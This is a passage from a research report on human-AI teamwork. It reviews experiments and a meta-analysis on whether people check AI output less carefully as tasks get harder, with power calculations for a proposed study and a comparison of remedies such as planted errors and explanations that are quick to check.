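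Many researchers use the NASA Task Load Index, which has people rate mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and their own performance. In a flight simulation that Gorin and colleagues describe, this score kept rising with difficulty, but pupils were widest at the medium level. A high score means the task felt demanding, but it doesn't show whether people kept trying. Researchers should ask separately how engaged people were, how strenuous the work felt and whether they thought they could still succeed.

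Synchrony between people's brain waves is the hardest of these measures to interpret. *When robots reshape teams* (Spenceley and Mehta, 2026) examined 22 teams in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. A mission commander and a safety officer worked with a navigator, who was either a researcher posing as a participant or a virtual robot. Synchrony was higher with the robot, while trust and perceived workload were similar, so more synchrony doesn't simply mean better teamwork. Two people who see the same ring at the same moment may also produce similar signals without coordinating. None of the explanations predicts whether synchrony should rise or fall, so measuring synchrony can't help us choose between them.

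### An experiment that could decide

Each explanation depends on something researchers can change, such as who sees the scores or how much a success is worth. Changing these factors would distinguish the explanations better than adding sensors would. The following version of the spacecraft task would largely separate them.

A computer program controls the thrust by the same rules in every team. Researchers choose at random whether to tell the team's two volunteers that the thrust is controlled by an AI or by a person in another room. The volunteers can send a few written commands, such as "slower", and the program always responds in the same way after the same short delay. Afterwards, the researchers ask the volunteers whether they believed they were working with an AI or a person.

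Other volunteers work alone, each steering a separate craft in one direction while an autopilot does the rest, and each gets a separate score. Another volunteer does the same nearby, so simply having someone else present can't explain a difference from the teams.

Each flight has rings of one size, and the sizes come in random order. After a miss, the program puts the craft back on course, so every team faces the same number of small rings. In some blocks the display shows how accurately each person steered, and in others it shows only the team's total. A few flights pay double, and the volunteers know in advance which ones.

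Teams with the supposed AI might do worse on small rings. If the gap closes when individual accuracy is visible, and people steer less accurately in the hidden blocks than volunteers do alone, loafing is the best explanation. If people's steering stays accurate but they send fewer commands and look less at the speed, they are focusing on their own part. If double pay closes the gap, they were not at their limit.

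Because the partner behaves identically under both labels, explaining the results by overload requires a further assumption, perhaps that people put thought into monitoring an AI that they wouldn't put into monitoring a person. If so, showing teams the program's next speed change should help those with the "AI" more, because it would make monitoring easier.

The main planned test is whether the label's effect grows with difficulty. Researchers also have to decide in advance how to measure that effect, because the choice can change the result. Suppose teams pass 98% of large rings with a "human" partner and 96% with an "AI" partner. For small rings, the figures are 70% and 55%. The gap grows from 2 percentage points to 15. But the odds of passing are about twice as high with the "human" partner for both sizes (49 against 24 for large rings, 2.3 against 1.2 for small ones), so the effect doesn't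 grow on that scale. Choosing ring sizes that keep every score well away from 0 and 100% would help.

### How many teams it would take

Researchers usually want at least 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 10 teams in one group and 12 in the other, a simple comparison has that much power only if the true difference is at least about 1.26 standard deviations. A true difference of 0.5 standard deviations would be significant only about one time in five. Those significant results would overstate the difference, because with so few teams the observed difference must reach about 0.89 standard deviations to be significant.

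For two equal groups, the number of teams needed in each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

*d* is the true difference, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual significance threshold and the 0.84 from 80% power. For *d* = 0.5 this gives 63, and a small correction raises it to 64.

To test whether a gap grows with difficulty, researchers can subtract each team's easy score from its hard score and compare these differences between the labels. If a team's two scores have a correlation of *r*, the standard deviation of the differences is √(2(1 − *r*)) times that of a single score. At a correlation of 0.5, the two standard deviations are equal, so detecting a gap that grows by 0.5 takes as many teams as detecting a gap of 0.5 at one difficulty level.

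| True effect, in standard deviations | Teams per label | Teams in total |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of 0.5 at one level of difficulty | 64 | 128 |
| Gap grows by 0.5, *r* = 0.5 | 64 | 128 |
| Gap grows by 0.5, *r* = 0.3 | 89 | 178 |
| Gap grows by 0.25, *r* = 0.5 | 253 | 506 |
| Gap grows by 0.5, with different teams at each level | About 250 | About 500 |
| Gap grows by 0.5 only when contributions are hidden, all *r* = 0.5 | 127 | 254 |

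The fourth row is probably the most realistic. If the gap is 0.25 on large rings and 0.5 on small ones, it has grown by only 0.25, and detecting that growth takes about four times as many teams as detecting the gap on the small rings. In the spacecraft experiment, the estimated gap grew by nearly 0.6 from easy to hard rings. Even if the true growth was that large, a proper test with 22 teams would have detected it only about a quarter of the time, assuming a correlation of 0.5.

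Showing that the label has no effect also takes many teams. If it has none, a study needs about 70 teams per label for an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of 0.5 in either direction.

A study with 128 teams of two volunteers needs 256 people, plus those who work alone. The spacecraft analysis included 54. Pairing each volunteer with only the program would halve the 256 but also remove the human teammate, whose presence may be one reason people keep trying.

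## What harder tasks do to reliance on AI systems

People who use AI at work more often review its output than use it to help steer a vehicle. They get an answer, a draft or a recommendation and decide how closely to check it. Checking less is sensible if the AI is better at the task than they are, but harmful if it lets through errors they would have caught.

For yes-or-no decisions, a short formula shows when checking pays. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*. A person who checks its answers overturns a share *d* of the wrong ones and, by mistake, a share *r* of the right ones. Checking raises accuracy only if

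(1 − *a*) × *d* > *a* × *r*

If the AI is right 85% of the time, someone who corrects half of its errors raises accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. They lose all of that gain if they also overturn 9% of its correct answers.

A harder task can change all three numbers. The AI may make more errors for the person to catch, but the person may also get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Roughly, people should check the AI's answers more on hard tasks if its skill falls faster than their own, and less if their own falls faster. So people who rely more on an AI for hard tasks haven't necessarily stopped trying.

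### Loafing, complacency and offloading

Suppose a translator reviews machine translations of contracts. She is loafing if she reads less carefully because a colleague will read the same pages and nobody will know who missed what. Automation complacency means monitoring a machine less after a run of correct output, for example if she pays less attention after two hundred pages without errors. This can happen even if she alone is responsible. She is offloading if she deliberately leaves the standard clauses to the machine and spends her time on the unusual ones.

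Making her misses visible should reduce loafing, and more frequent errors by the AI should reduce complacency. Offloading may need no remedy if she has chosen the right clauses to offload. In the circuit-board study, the misses came after the robot had marked every defect on 240 boards, so they fit complacency at least as well as loafing.

In *Offloading under cognitive load*, Wahn, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) gave 52 students a task that demands a lot of attention: watching 19 identical objects move around a screen for 11 seconds and trying to keep track of up to six of them. When working alone, the students chose to track 3.4 on average, close to the usual human limit of about four. When a computer tracked the rest, they chose 2.4, and their own accuracy rose from about 94% to 97%. They could say afterwards how many they had tracked, which suggests they chose the number deliberately.

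In the first experiment, nobody told the students how good the computer was, and 19% of them watched its targets at first but stopped after a few trials. The computer never made a mistake, so stopping did no harm, but they would not have noticed if it had begun to fail on the fortieth trial.

If anything, the students offloaded too little. A wrong selection lost a point and the computer was always right, so each target a student kept could only lower the joint score. Yet students who knew the computer was flawless still kept 2.2 targets. Wahn and colleagues suggest that the students wanted to avoid boredom or to do the job they had come for. A follow-up, *A bonus task boosts people's willingness to offload cognition to an algorithm*, found that people handed over tracking more readily when they had something else to do.

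### Mazes of three sizes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, varied task difficulty by using mazes that were 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side. People had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with a suggestion from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. They accepted more of the AI's wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on small ones.

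The researchers explain this by saying that people weigh effort against benefits. A larger maze takes more effort to solve, but accepting a suggestion is equally easy at every size. If so, making the AI's answer easier to check should help most on the hardest mazes, and it did. Some people saw the AI's proposed path highlighted, so they could see when a wrong path ran through a wall. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions on the largest mazes than people who saw only the suggested exit, but there was no clear difference on the small and medium mazes. A written list of steps ("left, up, right") didn't help, presumably because following it took too much work. When the highlight turned blue after crossing a wall, the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong suggestions.

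On the largest mazes, 114 people also accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. So at least some of them could have checked more than they did when the reward was one cent.

However, the experiment counts every accepted error as overreliance, including errors that the person couldn't have caught. Someone who gets lost searching a huge maze and takes the AI's suggestion is making a reasonable choice. The researchers kept small mazes only if all six test solvers got them right, and larger ones only if at least one solver got them wrong, while the AI's accuracy stayed at 80%. People were therefore probably better than the AI on small mazes and may have been worse on the largest, so some of the increase in reliance was probably sensible.

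The label on advice can also matter more on hard questions. When people estimate the size of a crowd in a photograph, they move further toward the advice they get on harder pictures. They move about four percentage points further still if the advice is labeled as coming from an algorithm rather than as the average guess of other people. Only the label differs in this comparison, but it measures how far people follow advice, not how hard they work.

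### Newer tests with generative AI

Recent experiments give mixed results on whether people rely on AI more when tasks get harder. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant they could consult. Hidden instructions made the assistant right on some puzzles and wrong on others. People consulted it on more than half of the puzzles. Compared with people who had no assistant, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Time pressure changed how well people did overall, but their accuracy still rose and fell with the assistant's.

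*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) had people check an AI's answers against a document. Those who also got an explanation from a language model accepted more answers and caught fewer errors than those with only the document. Their acceptance also rose for answers the AI had synthesized, which were harder to check. The maze experiments would lead us to expect this from an explanation that doesn't make errors easy to see.

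However, in an experiment by Toker and Akgun, described in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people used less AI-generated content as the tasks required more higher-order thinking. They may have thought the AI was worse at such tasks, or had more of their own to say. People also use AI for easy work. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) used easy and difficult versions of the same tasks and found that people overestimate how much they gain from using AI on the easy ones, such as naming the color you get by mixing white and black.

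The best version of the loafing view depends on what people believe about an AI's weaknesses. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success paid 50 cents.

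The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Whether the failures came on simple or complex diagrams changed bids by only about a cent, which could be chance. People also reacted weakly to the number of failures. If they expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, the value of using it fell by 20 cents, from 45 cents after one failure to 25 cents after five, but the average bid fell by only 6 cents. Because the test compares average bids, it can't show whether people learned to avoid the tool on the kind of diagram it got wrong.

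*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) reports a computer simulation in which overreliance rose from about 2% on easy tasks to 38% on hard ones with a poor AI. With a good AI, overreliance on hard tasks was 16%. A simulation shows only what its assumptions imply, so it can't replace observing people. Studies of how well people calibrate their reliance often leave out task difficulty, according to the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026).

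### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

A more reliable AI could make people check its work less, even if the task stays the same. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) models this effect and tests the model with professional recruiters.

In the model, a recruiter gets a payoff of 1 for a right decision. She can follow the AI without effort, or make an effort that lowers her payoff by *C* and be certain to decide correctly. She makes the effort only if the chance that the AI is wrong about a candidate is greater than *C*. If *C* is 0.2, she looks into a candidate when the AI's recommendation has a 70% chance of being right, but not when it has a 90% chance.

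The decision-maker is always right with a useless AI, because she does all the work herself, and with a perfect AI, because she always follows it. With an AI between these extremes, she follows some wrong recommendations, so improving a weak AI can lower her accuracy. A harder task raises *C* and makes her follow the AI more often. But if the AI is also less certain about hard cases, she has more reason to look for herself.

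Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview based on math ability alone. He had made the applications from the records of an international test of adult skills, so he knew how good each candidate was at math. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. He told those with an AI how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback. The results cover the other 32 and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

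| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score including confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Same decision as the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the worse AI had a negligible advantage in correct decisions (P = 0.52) and a borderline advantage on the score that also counts their confidence (P = 0.06, or 0.05 with more control variables). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. He points out that the instructions for the two AIs differed only in a number and a few words, such as whether the tool had performed "well" or "very well".

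The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while those with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer. So the worse AI increased people's effort compared with working alone, but the better AI didn't reduce it. The number of clicks, Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, did not differ significantly.

The table's figures for the 75% AI are also hard to reconcile. Two judges who are each right 75% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated, would make the same decision on about 63% of applications. Recruiters agreed with the 75% AI on only 53%. To agree that rarely and still be right 75% of the time, they would have had to spot about 95% of the AI's errors, although recruiters without AI misjudged more than a quarter of the candidates. Either this AI was less accurate on these applications than Dell'Acqua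 states, or something is wrong with the measure of agreement.

The figures for the 85% AI are more plausible, so they can go into the formula for checking. They imply that recruiters caught about half of the AI's errors, which gained 8 percentage points, but overturned about a fifth of its correct recommendations, which lost 18. As Collins observes, they would have done better on this task by leaving the decision to the AI.

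### Algorithmic loafing

Inuwa-Dutse and colleagues propose that a run of correct decisions from an AI leads people to agree with it mindlessly. They call this algorithmic loafing, which is mostly complacency in this report's terms. They tested the idea with 239 people in a criminal justice setting, under eight conditions. Some people first saw a series of correct decisions meant to induce the habit. Some saw explanations, and for some an outside person validated the decisions.

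These forms of transparency mostly left overall accuracy unchanged, but groups differed when the AI was wrong. People who saw only explanations were better at overriding its errors, while those the researchers had led into algorithmic loafing did poorly. Inuwa-Dutse and colleagues warn that explanations can also make an AI look more competent and so encourage loafing. They recommend making people's work visible, hoping that being seen will motivate them as an audience does.

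### Which party is stronger alone

The largest summary of how people perform with generative AI is the meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*. AI agents update it by searching for new papers, deciding which ones qualify and extracting the numbers. In October 2026 it contained 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. It covers real systems and excludes Wizard of Oz studies such as the spacecraft experiment.

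On average, people with AI performed 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better. This comparison makes the combination look slightly worse than it is, because the higher of two measured scores is more likely to be inflated by chance. Still, the researchers found a similar pattern in 2024 with mostly older kinds of AI (0.64 better and 0.23 worse).

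The strongest predictor of whether AI helped people was whether the person or the AI performed better alone. People gained a lot from AI when the AI was stronger, but not when they were (P = 0.007). A harder task could therefore make the AI more or less useful, depending on whose performance it hurts more.

Combinations of people and AI also did better when the two divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks, both compared with people alone (P = 0.005) and compared with whichever of the two did better alone (P = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues ran many of these exploratory analyses without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways. Task difficulty is not among the predictors they report.

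### What might keep people checking

**Visible individual contributions** reduce loafing in human groups, but for people reviewing AI output, the closest evidence comes from rewards for individual accuracy, such as the 50-cent bonus on hard mazes. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, half of the 450 participants got a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on their answers. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, this raised the share of faulty advice they rejected from 20% to 42%. They still failed to reject more than half of the faulty advice, and people who review real AI output seldom get immediate feedback.

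The meta-analysis supports dividing the work between the person and the AI, and the students who tracked moving objects became more accurate when a computer tracked some of the objects. But this division leaves nobody to check the AI's part. Separate roles are therefore a good remedy for overload, but a risky one for complacency if the serious errors occur in the AI's part.

Making a first judgment before seeing the AI's answer reduced misses in Kunar's experiments on searching for rare cancers. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a less encouraging experiment on measures that force people to think, such as a wait before the AI's explanation appears. People accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI but also fewer right ones, and they did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. A first judgment also takes the time the AI was supposed to save, and it will be little more than a guess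 if the task is beyond the person.

**Planted errors.** If one AI output in a hundred contains an error, a manager could add known errors until one in ten does, then remove them after the review. This should counter complacency and show how many errors each reviewer catches. None of the experiments described here tested it on reviewers of AI output. In visual search, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones but also led to more false alarms. Reviewers might likewise start to overturn correct output. On hard tasks, the planted errors would also have to be as subtle as the real ones, or catching them would show that reviewers were paying attention but not that they could find the real errors.

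The highlighted mazes are the best evidence for explanations that are quick to check, but a line through a wall is an unusually obvious mistake. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested more detailed advice together with explanations in plain language. The share of cases in which people followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. But the increase came from a change in how often people followed the AI, and they got no better at spotting its errors. The AI was right 75% of the time, so someone who always followed it would have scored 75%.

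| Remedy | Closest test | Tested on hard tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Visible individual contributions | Bonus for each correct maze | Only the bonus, on hard mazes without an easy comparison |
| Separate roles | Meta-analysis; tracking moving objects | Tracking was demanding, but had no easy version |
| First judgment before the AI's answer | Search for rare cancers | Targets were rare, with no easy comparison described |
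| Planted errors | Bursts of frequent targets in visual search | No |
| Explanations that are quick to check | Highlighted mazes | Yes, on three sizes of maze |

The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* (2026) suggests marking borderline cases as uncertain, or having people engage with a case before they see the AI's recommendation. It stresses that Dell'Acqua doesn't recommend deliberately using a worse AI.

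### From flying together to checking afterwards

Much of the research on human-AI teams concerns people who act at the same time as the AI. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 studies, many of them on games, aviation, the military or emergency response. They conclude that such teams work best when people can predict the AI and adjust how much they delegate as the task progresses. Someone reviewing a finished report has less need to do either, because the report doesn't change while they read it. They don't have to time their actions to it, and staying silent does no harm.

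Trust can also have opposite effects in the two settings. The spacecraft task succeeds only if every pilot does their part, whereas in review either partner can catch an error. So if people come to trust an AI as much as the volunteers came to trust Alice, they have reason to keep working as pilots but to put in less effort as reviewers.

Feedback can also be slower in document review. A pilot who stops paying attention sees the craft miss a ring within seconds, whereas a reviewer who approves a faulty contract may not find out for a year, or ever, so complacency can last much longer. Overload may be easier for a reviewer to escape, because they can usually stop, reread a page or ask a colleague, unless they have a backlog.

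Some jobs combine the two. A programmer may supervise an AI agent that works for hours, stops to ask questions and then hands over thousands of lines of code. Experiments on real-time teamwork are a reasonable guide to how the programmer will handle the questions, but the studies with recruiters and mazes are probably a better guide to how they will handle the code.
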